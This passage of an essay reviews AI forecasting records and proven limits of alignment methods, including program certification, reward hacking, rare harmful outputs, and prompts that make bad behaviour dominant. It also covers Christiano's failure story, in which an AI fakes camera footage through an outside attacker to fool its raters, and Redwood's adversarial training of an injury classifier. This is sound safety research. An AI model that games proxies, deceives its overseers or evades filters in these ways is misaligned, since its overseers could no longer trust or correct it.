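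Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet that would test their disagreement. Yudkowsky expected fairly ordinary progress until AI suddenly became powerful enough to end the world, while Christiano expected AI to transform the economy over several years first. Both would predict the next year or two by extending current trends, so most ordinary events could not show who was right. They did differ on investment. Christiano expected it to reach trillions of dollars before the decisive systems arrived, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so investment is moving toward the level Christiano expected.

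### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason to doubt such predictions. In 1957 he argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on future discoveries, and "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who predicted the transistor in 1900 in enough detail to explain how it works would have invented it then.

This is a serious problem for claims about all future methods. The claim that nobody will ever find a way to control a very capable AI covers ideas that nobody has had yet, so it needs a principle that applies whatever those ideas turn out to be. Popper accepted that such principles exist. He thought that every law of nature can be stated as a prohibition, such as that you cannot build a perpetual motion machine. According to his argument, we can therefore exclude some results in advance, even though we cannot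 foresee a discovery in detail.

The possibility of new discoveries gives almost no reason to doubt an expert's claim about a fixed class of methods. Wantzel's theorem, for example, covers every compass-and-straightedge construction, including those no one has found yet. New knowledge may give people other tools, but it cannot add a construction that the rules do not already allow.

Many claims about AI seem to cover a fixed class of techniques but do not. In another 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that GPT-3's success had not convinced him that the same design would perform as well as people if it were just scaled up to about 300 trillion parameters. That is a fairly definite technique, and nobody has tried it at that size. Developers instead changed the technique, by training models to reason in writing and letting them use other software. A broader claim that "language models"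 could not match people would have covered these later changes too.

Popper's argument does not help optimists either. The claim that someone will find a solution in time is also a prediction about future knowledge.

### Errors that compound

The best-known argument that language models cannot work in their present form is about a fixed class, and it uses only one line of mathematics. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, put it forward in 2023. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

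P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If a language model has an independent 1% chance of going wrong at each token, the probability that its answer is still correct is about 37% after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. Yann LeCun accepted that training could lower the error rate, but thought the problem would remain as long as models write one token at a time.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula gives the probability of making no mistakes at all. This equals the probability of success only if errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and impossible to correct. The result is very different if the model can correct itself. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of spoiling correct work and a 20% chance of repairing faulty work. The share of correct work then settles at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, and stays there.

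Even if a model never corrects its mistakes, a small reduction in its error rate per step, e, greatly increases the number of steps it can complete. The model has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69/e steps without an error, so reducing e from 1% to 0.1% raises that number from 69 to about 690.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi to test a way to correct errors. In this puzzle a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and then failed completely as the number grew. The paper used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

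They gave each move to a separate call to the model, which received only the current position, the previous move and the general strategy. For each move they kept asking for answers until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

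With an error rate of 1%, a small increase in k is enough to turn almost certain failure into almost certain success:

| Required lead, k | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The lead required for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so correcting errors remains practical on very long tasks. In the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model, made every move correctly with a lead of three.

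Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. When each answer has less than a 50% chance of being right and the wrong answers agree, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two answers were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these were often signs of confused reasoning. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

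The puzzle was also unusually well suited to voting. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, each with one right answer that was easy to compare with others. If ten models write ten different programs, a simple vote cannot settle which is best, and the models may all have misunderstood the instructions in the same way. The experiment therefore shows that a 1% error rate does not by itself prevent success on long tasks, but it does not show that voting will work on most of them. Every answer still came from a model that writes one token at a time, the part LeCun thought had to be abandoned, although he could reply that a system of a million separate calls is a new design.

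Other systems now manage long tasks without a vote at every step. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games when its harness preserved its reasoning between moves. A player can often recover from a bad move in such games.

### Famous predictions

People who argue about AI often quote their opponents' worst predictions, and both sides have made many bad ones. The table includes claims by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI; Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning; Elon Musk, the head of Tesla; LeCun; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models.

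| Date | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Simon: machines will be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do" | False in 1985 |
| November 2016 | Hinton: "People should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning will do better within five years | Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021 |
| April 2019 | Musk: next year Tesla will have "over a million robotaxis on the road" | It had none in 2020 |
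| January 2022 | LeCun: a model trained on text is "never going to learn" that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Language models answered such questions correctly within about a year |
| December 2022 | Marcus, on the coming GPT-4: "Fluent hallucinations will still be common" | True when OpenAI released it in March 2023 |
| March 2024 | Marcus, on the rest of the year: "No robust solution to hallucinations" | True at the end of 2024 |

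A list of failed predictions is very weak evidence about which side is more reliable. Suppose one group makes 1,000 predictions and gets 90% right, while another makes 1,000 and gets 50% right. The first group still has 100 failures, more than enough for an embarrassing list. To compare the groups, we would need to know all their predictions, including the ones that are rarely quoted.

Phrasing also matters. A claim that AI will never do something can be refuted at any time, but it can't be confirmed by any date. A claim that AI will do something by 2020 can fail as soon as 2020 ends. Marcus's two predictions count as successes only because they had a deadline. Details also get lost, such as Hinton's caveat that it might take ten years.

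### Forecasts with scores

A fairer test is to choose the questions in advance and ask people for probabilities. Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually did this for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. In late 2021, Christiano first put the chance of an AI succeeding by the end of 2025 below 4%. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds, he settled on 8% for a gold medal, while Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

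In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the organisers certified only Google's result because OpenAI had not officially entered.

If one forecaster gives 16% to something that happens and another gives it 8%, the first thought it twice as likely. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the first by two to one. If no system had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour. The result therefore favours Yudkowsky, but one such result is far from enough to settle their wider disagreement. Both also thought gold was unlikely.

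Whether a forecast was right can depend on its exact terms. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any year from 2022 to 2025. He usually counted problem 6 as the hardest, but he counted problem 3 instead if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants had fully solved. But problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and AlphaProof did not solve it. A newspaper could truthfully have reported that AI had solved the hardest problem, even though it had not done so by Christiano's definition.

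Other forecasts about mathematics were also too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores on several AI benchmarks. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected about 13% by June 2022, and the best model reached 50%. Their forecasts were also too low for a broad test of knowledge, though by less, and slightly too high for a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate interference.

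Alexander Wei, then Steinhardt's doctoral student, predicted that the best score on MATH would be 30% by July 2025, and thought that everyone else was too optimistic. Although he worked in the field, results from the year after he made the prediction showed that he was wrong. He recalled the prediction when he announced OpenAI's gold-medal result, in a post quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025).

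More recent expert forecasts have had the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI specialists, asked for predictions about a difficult coding benchmark in 2026. The median expert forecast was 14%, but AI has already reached 33% on one set of its problems. Problem sets can differ in difficulty, so the true error may be smaller or larger than this gap.

Mathematics and coding are not typical of everything people want from AI. Their answers are relatively easy to check, so models are easier to train on them, and developers compete for high scores on well-known benchmarks. These results are a good reason to discount an expert who predicts that AI will take a long time to succeed on this kind of test. They are much weaker evidence about experts who doubt that an alignment method will work, because nobody has collected a comparable set of scored forecasts about alignment.

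## What has been proved about the limits of alignment methods?

Few people have made scored forecasts about alignment methods, but researchers have proved theorems about their limits. The theorems concern four tasks: checking that a system is safe, inferring what people want from their behavior, training a system on a stand-in for what they want, and making bad outputs rare. Most of the theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every case but leave many weaker guarantees possible. Some writers have drawn much broader conclusions than the theorems support.

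### Certifying programs before they run

AI agents often do their work by writing small programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads each program and decides whether it may run. Every decision needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a computer can check in finite time, although finding one may take any amount of time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules separately:

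- Safety: the program never performs a forbidden action, such as opening a safe.
- Confidentiality: the program publishes the same output whichever of two secrets it receives.
- Response: the program eventually answers every request.

| Rule | Certificates for every program that breaks it | Certificates for every program that obeys it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Possible | Impossible |
| Confidentiality | Impossible | Impossible |
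| Response | Impossible | Impossible |

If a program opens the safe, the number of steps it takes is a certificate, because anyone can check it by running the program for that long. Safe programs cannot all have certificates, because that would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that runs P on x and then opens the safe. The new program is safe exactly when P never halts on x. If every safe program had a certificate, a computer could run P on x while searching for a certificate for the new program. Eventually either P would halt or the search would find a certificate, so we would know whether P halts on x. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the same construction in 2021 to argue that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligent AI.

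Neither the programs that obey the response rule nor those that break it can all be certified. A program that runs P on x before answering breaks the rule exactly when P never halts. A program that answers request number n only if P is still running after n steps obeys the rule exactly when P never halts. Certificates for every program in either group would therefore also solve the halting problem. Similar programs settle the two confidentiality cases.

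Pérez-Acle also proves which rules about visible behaviour can be fully covered by certificates. They are the rules for which a finite record of what a program has done is always enough to show that it complied, whatever it does later. A rule that a program must publish a signed statement before it acts qualifies, but a rule that it must never do something, or must eventually serve everyone, does not. He therefore advises people who need certificates to write rules that require a visible action.

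One can even write a safe program that a given rulebook cannot approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook never approves an unsafe program, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and never opens the safe. In Pérez-Acle's tests with four simple certifiers, this program was always less than 1,000 characters longer than the certifier that could not approve it.

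A time limit makes every case decidable, because the checker can run the program until the limit. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than that on every program. As in the halting proof, a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker reaches its verdict well before the limit, the program has time to make that verdict wrong.

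A gatekeeper can still be useful despite these results. It needs only a checkable set of programs that includes every program it must admit and none that it must reject. Linux already uses this approach for small programs that extend its core. Its verifier admits the ones it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are harmless. If an agent needs only a few simple kinds of programs, a strict rule like this may barely restrict its work.

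Difficult programs may also be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that only 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe programs of a given length, but a 64-step test missed only two in total, and a 128-step test missed none. This is weak evidence about capable agents, because they do not write programs at random. The worst case is a better guide to an agent that is trying to get past the gatekeeper.

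### Systems designed to be checked

In "Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment" (2025), Gabriel Melo and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from Rice's theorem. They propose building only systems that come with a proof of alignment, which the theorem allows. Developers would start with a finite set of operations proved to be aligned and combine them in ways that preserve alignment. They would also require every system to reach a final state after finitely many steps. Infinitely many systems meet these conditions.

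Requiring a system to halt does not by itself make its safety decidable. Suppose a program receives a number n, runs another program P for n steps, and opens the safe if P has halted by then. This program always halts, but it never opens the safe for any n if and only if P never halts. Limiting the length of the input makes the question decidable, since a computer could in principle try every input. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, so in practice the proof has to come from how developers build the system.

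Whether a property proved for each part of a program also holds for the whole depends on the property. If no part has access to a safe, the whole program cannot open it, however the parts fit together. But confidentiality can fail when parts are combined. For example, one part might publish a random bit, and another might publish whether the secret bit matches it. Neither output alone reveals anything about the secret, but together they reveal it. A developer would also need to define "aligned" precisely enough to prove that a system is aligned, and to build a useful system from operations simple enough to prove things about. The behaviour of a trained neural network comes from millions or billions of learned numbers, few of which have a meaning that anyone could use in a proof.

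In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) rejects Melo's solution for another reason. He accepts that one can decide whether a fixed, finite system is safe, though this may take far too long in the worst case. But a system that rewrites itself may change its configuration, so he thinks a guarantee must cover every finite configuration. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can even list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. His proof uses a statement that describes a complete record of a program's run, ending when the program halts. A finite record like this exists exactly when the program halts, so the statement that no such record exists is true in every finite structure exactly when the program runs forever.

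Like Rice's theorem, this rules out only a single procedure that works for all statements. A developer needs to prove only one statement about one design. Such a proof can cover infinitely many configurations, as the earlier proof about sorting covers lists of every length.

Gumbau Mezquita also has a theorem about self-modification, covering rules that turn any program into a modified one and sometimes destroy a desired property. Under some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the modification leaves the property as it was, present or absent. This follows from Rice's theorem and seems correct. But it does not follow, as he concludes, that a system can have a certificate of lasting safety only once it has stopped changing what it does.

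As a counterexample, suppose the desired property is that a program outputs an even number for every input. A modification adds 2 to all the outputs if the output for input 0 is at least 10, and otherwise adds 1 to all of them. This rule meets the theorem's conditions. A program that always outputs 10 becomes one that always outputs 12, then 14, and so on. It never stops changing, yet we can prove that its outputs will always be even. For any program known to have the property, we can tell whether the next version will have it by running the program once on input 0, so the undecidability comes from programs whose current behaviour nobody can determine.

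Other modification rules are undecidable even for programs known to be safe now. A system could still modify itself under such a rule if it made only changes it could prove safe, but it would have to give up some harmless improvements, just as the Linux verifier rejects some harmless programs.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

A proof of alignment requires a statement of what people want. One way to learn this is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can never determine those goals. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value the person places on each outcome, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

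Many different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour. Someone who perfectly maximises a reward function R behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises −R, although they want opposite things. Someone who wants nothing and follows fixed habits could also behave the same way. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

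Even when a person makes occasional mistakes, their choices alone do not show which option they prefer. Suppose a person picks tea over coffee nine times out of ten. Under the usual formula for preference ratings, in which the chance of choosing an option depends on the difference in value, this person values tea about 2.2 units (ln 9) more than coffee. But if people tend to choose what they value less, the same data imply that the person values coffee 2.2 units more. Further observations would make the estimate of the difference more accurate but would not show which drink the person prefers.

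Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour probably won't reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes what a person wants and how they choose their actions. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. "This person wants to do exactly what they did" needs hardly any more than that, so it is always close to the simplest. The explanation we would consider reasonable, with real goals and particular human weaknesses, probably takes longer to describe.

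Researchers can still add an assumption about how people's choices relate to their goals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, assumes that annotators are more likely to choose the answer they value more. Few people would object to that, so the example with opposite goals isn't a practical problem, but systematic mistakes are. If annotators often choose a convincing wrong answer over a correct one, nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether they value persuasive writing or failed to notice the error. Someone has to use information from outside the ratings to decide which choices count as mistakes. A system that only imitates people doesn't need this distinction, but it will copy their mistakes.

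### Rewarding a stand-in

Even when developers know what they want, they often have to train a system on a proxy that is easier to measure. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues asked when this is completely safe. They call a proxy reward hackable if the system can change its policy (its way of choosing actions) in a way that raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

Suppose a robot can divide eight hours between cleaning a kitchen, cleaning a bedroom and standing idle. Its owner values an hour of cleaning in either room at 1 point, but the proxy gives 2 points for an hour in the kitchen and 1 for an hour in the bedroom. If the robot switches from three hours in the kitchen and four in the bedroom to five in the kitchen and one in the bedroom, the proxy rises from 10 to 11, while the true value falls from 7 to 6.

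Skalse and colleagues proved that this is almost unavoidable if the robot can choose any policy, including random mixtures. A proxy can then be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each situation. In the example, each schedule is a point on a graph of the hours spent in the two rooms. Schedules with the same true value lie on one line, and schedules with the same proxy value lie on another. Unless the lines are parallel, moving in some direction raises the proxy value and lowers the true value.

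The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but optimising the proxy can still end well. A robot that maximises this proxy spends all eight hours in the kitchen, which the owner values at 8 points, the highest possible score. If the owner instead values each bedroom hour at 2 points and each kitchen hour at 1, the same robot scores only 8 of a possible 16. The proxy is hackable in both cases, so the definition of hackability doesn't distinguish a harmless error from a serious one.

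The size of the error is often more useful to know. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward for every policy, the policy that maximises the proxy has a true reward at most 2ε below that of the best policy, because the proxy can overrate the first by ε and underrate the second by ε. It is hard to show that the proxy stays this accurate for policies nobody has tried, since optimisation tends to find the ones it overrates. In experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues (2023), training against a learned reward at first raised the score from a more reliable measure, then lowered it. Developers can stop training early, keep the system close to behaviour they have checked, or let it choose from a fixed list of policies. With a finite list, a proxy can be unhackable without matching the true ranking exactly.

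### Making bad outputs rare

Much alignment training makes bad answers less likely without making them impossible. A common form balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. Its ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Since e^(r/β) is never zero, every answer that was possible before training remains possible. For example, if a harmful answer has a probability of 2%, and r/β is −10 for that answer and 0 for all others, training reduces its probability to slightly less than one in a million.

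Even a low rate of harmful responses may be too high for a system with many users. If each response has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the chance that five million independent responses are all harmless is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^5,000,000, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one harmful response is therefore about 99%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the rate per response would have to be about two in a billion.

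In 2023 Yotam Wolf and colleagues proved that a rare behaviour can become common after a suitable prompt. They treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Each sentence of the prompt is evidence about which part is producing the text, and the model updates their weights to match. Suppose the bad part starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence is ten times as likely to come from the bad part as from the good one. After six sentences the two parts have about equal weight, and after eight the bad part has 99%. If the bad part started at one in a trillion instead, the prompt would need only six more sentences.

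The theorem assumes that the prompt can be long enough and that each added sentence keeps providing evidence. A real model is not literally a mixture of two parts, so how well the result applies is an empirical question. The theorem also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not how hard it is to find. Limiting prompt length would weaken the result, and removing the bad part of the model altogether would avoid it.

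Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, ask whether a filter could catch the bad answers that remain. They call training support-preserving if every answer that was possible before training is still possible after it. They state that for any class of filters that can query the model at most q times per prompt, the rate of harmful answers stays above some positive constant. As stated, this is false, because a filter that always returns the same refusal makes no queries and lets nothing harmful through.

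A narrower version is true when the filter must return one of q answers from the model. If each answer is independently harmful with probability p, all of them are harmful with probability p^q, and even a perfect filter must then return a harmful one. This probability falls quickly as q grows. With p = 1% and four answers, it is one in 100 million.

In experiments with prompts designed to cause harmful answers, the measured rates were much higher. For the largest model, with 120 billion parameters, the best filter reduced the rate from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. If every prompt had the same 24% chance of a harmful answer, a perfect filter choosing among 16 answers would have reduced the rate to about one in eight billion. The remaining harm must therefore come from mistakes by the filters, or from prompts that nearly always produce harmful answers. Both the filters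 and the labels for harmful answers relied largely on keywords, and the rate was still falling at the largest number of queries. Dutt and colleagues accept that their measurements are not definitive lower bounds, and they do not claim that alignment is impossible.

Sarah Ball and colleagues have proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient external filter can reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

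### Two arguments that alignment is impossible

In two papers, Jasper Yao makes much stronger claims than these theorems. In *The Alignment Trap* (2025), Yao argues that aligning AI through machine learning is a logical contradiction, and offers five kinds of mathematical proof.

Yao sees a contradiction in using machine learning to teach safety. People use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, but Yao thinks a model needs comprehensive examples to learn the rules of safety, and that nobody could produce those examples without having a complete list of the rules. However, people can often judge a case without being able to state a rule, as they do when they label photographs of cats. The examples also don't have to cover every case. In the earlier example, 212 records were enough for a gardener to choose among infinitely many temperature intervals. Learning from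 examples leaves some errors, so Yao's argument counts only against perfect safety.

Yao tries to prove geometrically that safe neural networks have measure zero, meaning that a random choice of parameters has zero probability of producing one. Yao defines a safety margin that changes continuously with the parameters, and calls a network safe if its margin is at least ε. Yao then claims that there are unsafe networks arbitrarily close to every safe one. This contradicts the assumed continuity, because if a network's margin is well above ε, all networks with nearly the same parameters are also safe. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the simulation's safety threshold.

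Even if safe networks did have measure zero, training might still find them. Yao assumes that a typical training path misses such a small set, but training does not move at random. The number 0 has measure zero on the number line, yet gradient descent on x² moves steadily towards it from any starting point if the steps are small enough.

The proof about verification is sounder. For a system whose input has m bits, Yao shows that checking for perfect safety is coNP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case if P and NP differ. The proof takes a logical formula with m variables and builds a system that acts unsafely on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. Checking that the system is perfectly safe then means checking that the formula is always true, which is a standard hard problem. The same argument works if the system may fail on a share of inputs, provided the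 share is below 2⁻ᵐ.

Yao claims that this makes checking for an error rate of one in a billion intractable. But one in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m is at most 29. Such a system has at most about 540 million possible inputs, all of which a computer can try. For systems with longer inputs, the proof does not cover this error rate, and random testing may be enough. If the true rate were above one in a billion, 4.6 billion independent tests would reveal a failure with 99% probability, provided that the testers could recognise one. But Yao makes the good point that a capable system or an attacker may look for the inputs that cause failures, and random tests do not measure that risk.

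The remaining arguments are weaker:

- Yao points out that a learner needs about a million random examples to see a one-in-a-million disaster. This is right, but engineers can construct examples of rare events, as they do in flight simulators.
- Yao calculates that only one in 65,536 functions of four bits is safe, and that the share shrinks extremely fast as the number of bits grows. This assumes that exactly one function is safe. The same count applies to any particular function, including the ones a pocket calculator computes correctly.
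- Yao claims that no list of alignment techniques can include one that works on every system. A technique that replaces every system with one that does nothing is a counterexample, though a useless one.
- Yao claims that improving a model's abilities generally makes it less safe, because abilities depend on broad patterns and safety on sharp exceptions. The paper offers this as a proof sketch but derives nothing about the direction in which training moves a real model.

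Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, argues that every useful neural network must behave catastrophically, because large enough networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, and some of those functions are catastrophic. The conclusion does not follow. The approximation result shows that a large enough network would behave catastrophically with some choice of weights, but a trained network has one particular set of weights, which may compute a safe function.

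The paper also uses "catastrophic" to mean that a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. Neural networks do have this weakness, since tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier misidentify it. But this sensitivity is not the same as harm. Under the paper's definition, a thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees is catastrophic at exactly 20 degrees, but a system that gives everyone the same dangerous advice is not.

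Yao relies on a theorem by Hassler Whitney for the claim that almost every smooth function has such points everywhere. But the theorem shows that a typical smooth map from the plane to itself folds only along curves, with isolated cusps, so most of the plane contains no such points.

We can also check one of the formulas. For inputs with two dimensions and a tolerance of 0.001, Yao calculates that the largest safe network has a complexity of 0.000028. A single neuron has a complexity of 1, so the formula implies that a one-neuron network would be unstable for nearly 100% of inputs. But for a neuron of the usual type, the boundary is a single straight line, and in a circle of radius 1, the points within 0.001 of a line cover at most 0.13% of the area. Because the formula is so far off in this simple case, the paper's figures for large language models are not evidence about those models.

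### How low does the risk have to be?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, takes a more moderate position. He accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but denies that anyone can guarantee alignment in the open-ended conditions where people use AI. He also thinks that human values are too contested and changeable to provide a single target, and that even aligned systems could cause harm when they interact with one another and with institutions. He objects to treating alignment as a problem that someone can solve once and for all.

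The theorems support him on general guarantees. A procedure that works on every system and every input must handle the worst case, and for sufficiently general systems such a procedure does not exist or takes too long. But people rarely ask for this from other technologies. Regulators approve airliners because the measured risk is very low, without proof that they will never crash. On this view, an AI system also needs good evidence that its risk is low enough for its use.

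Großmann agrees that many applications do not need perfect behaviour, but he gives three reasons why a low failure rate may not be enough. A system may run so often that rare failures add up. One failure may cause others, for instance if a system copies itself. Competition may also favour systems that perform better but are less aligned, so the failure rate may rise over time.

These are reasons to limit the total expected harm rather than the error rate per response. The calculation with five million responses already allows for repeated use, but it assumes that failures are independent. If failures come in groups of 1,000, perhaps because many users send the same request, there are only 5,000 independent chances of failure. The chance of any failure then drops from 99% to 0.5%, but a failure produces 1,000 harmful responses at once. The expected number of harmful responses is five in both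 cases, and which case is worse depends on whether people can recover from many failures at once.

A risk estimate can also include failures that cause other failures. If each failure causes r others on average, and r is below 1, one initial failure leads to 1/(1 − r) failures in total. With r = 0.5, five initial failures become 10, and with r = 0.9 they become 50. If r is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and making the first failure rarer only delays the spread. Developers would then need to prevent the spread itself, for example by restricting a system's access to other computers.

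Großmann's third reason is harder to include, because an old measurement may not apply to a system or environment that has changed. Developers would have to keep measuring and be able to withdraw the system if the risk rose. Großmann also recommends continuous monitoring, so the practical disagreement is smaller than his title suggests.

Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal that David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, would replace some of the measurement with proof. Developers would write a mathematical model of the world and a safety specification, and a verifier would prove an upper limit on the probability of harm. Großmann objects that the guarantee assumes the model is accurate, which is a strong assumption in a changing environment. That is true, but the proposal would give people a definite assumption to check. The guarantee would be most useful when the relevant part of the world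 is simple and well understood, as with a machine that has few moving parts.

It is hardest to show by measurement that a risk is low when the failure would be irreversible, because people cannot wait for it to happen several times to estimate its rate. They have to rely on milder failures, weaker systems or artificial tests, and argue that these resemble the case they are worried about.

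## Can alignment methods be tested before the systems they are meant for exist?

Researchers can test parts of an alignment method on existing systems and reason about how the whole method might fail. Both approaches have exposed serious problems early, but neither gives strong reason to expect a method to keep working on a much more capable system.

### Failure stories

Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes a procedure that needs no experiments. He proposes a training algorithm, then looks for any plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he revises or replaces the algorithm. He also rejects algorithms that could not compete with less safe ones. He guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could tell such a story.

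In one of Christiano's examples, an AI predicts what a set of cameras would show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan whose video they rate highest. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. One plan would change some configuration files and send an innocent-looking email to an outside attacker, who would take over the cameras. The cameras would then show a fiction that looks better than any real outcome, so the AI chooses that plan. Christiano rejected the algorithm because nothing he knew ruled this story out, though he did not claim it would happen.

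An obvious revision is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. This can still fail if the AI found its model of the world by searching through a vast number of candidates, and the model lets it predict events that no camera records, such as what code a computer is running. If nobody can divide that search into pieces small enough for the assistants, they cannot find out what the AI predicts about those events, and the plan to fake the videos succeeds again.

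Christiano next considered searching only for models of the world that people can understand with help. In the failure story for this approach, an AI simulates individual atoms. Because the recorded data are somewhere among the atoms, people could use the simulation to predict the videos without learning which atoms make up a person or a hacked computer. This story turned out to contradict itself, since a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that computer. But the same problem arises without the contradiction if the AI uses concepts that are simpler than atoms and still unfamiliar to people, so he went back to revising the algorithm.

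Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he decides that a story of how an algorithm could fail is convincing enough to abandon the algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until something proves otherwise, which he called "a pretty low bar". This makes the procedure fast, because finding one such story is usually easier than accurately predicting what a neural network will learn. It also means that a rejected algorithm might work well in practice, as SAT solvers do despite performing badly in the worst case.

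*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes the procedure as a game between a builder, who makes proposals, and a breaker, who looks for counterexamples. One commenter objected that players who keep assuming speculative dangers end up exploring a tiny and contorted set of solutions. For example, an AI rewarded for approaching a diamond might come to value either diamonds or the reward itself. The commenter would rather find out which training conditions lead to each result than reject the method because the second is possible.

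The game allows a builder to claim only that a method will probably work, and to answer a counterexample with evidence that it is unlikely. This version seems better when researchers can get such evidence. The worst-case version is more useful for deciding what evidence to look for.

### Stand-ins for the missing parts

Researchers can often specify an alignment method as a machine-learning problem before they can build all its parts. They can then test it by replacing the missing parts with people, simpler models or a hand-written search, usually on an easier task. If the method fails even though the substitutes are capable enough for the task, the difficulty may lie in the method itself. If it works, the researchers have at least learned how to build some of the parts.

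Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used this strategy to study adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make a model fail, an overseer confirms the failures, and developers train the model on them. People acted as both adversary and overseer in Redwood's experiment, though a very capable model might require other AI systems in those roles.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues set the task of continuing a three-sentence story excerpt with one more sentence in which no character is injured. A language model wrote the sentences, and a classifier discarded any whose estimated probability of describing an injury was above about 0.2%. They trained the classifier on nearly 19,000 examples from attempts to fool it. Contractors wrote some by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased others, and contractors produced the rest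 with a tool that suggested which words to change.

After this training, contractors needed 26 minutes instead of 13 to fool the classifier when they used the tool, and 44 instead of 20 when they didn't. But on ordinary examples, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after. With so few misses, the true miss rate could be from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test was too small to detect a moderate improvement.

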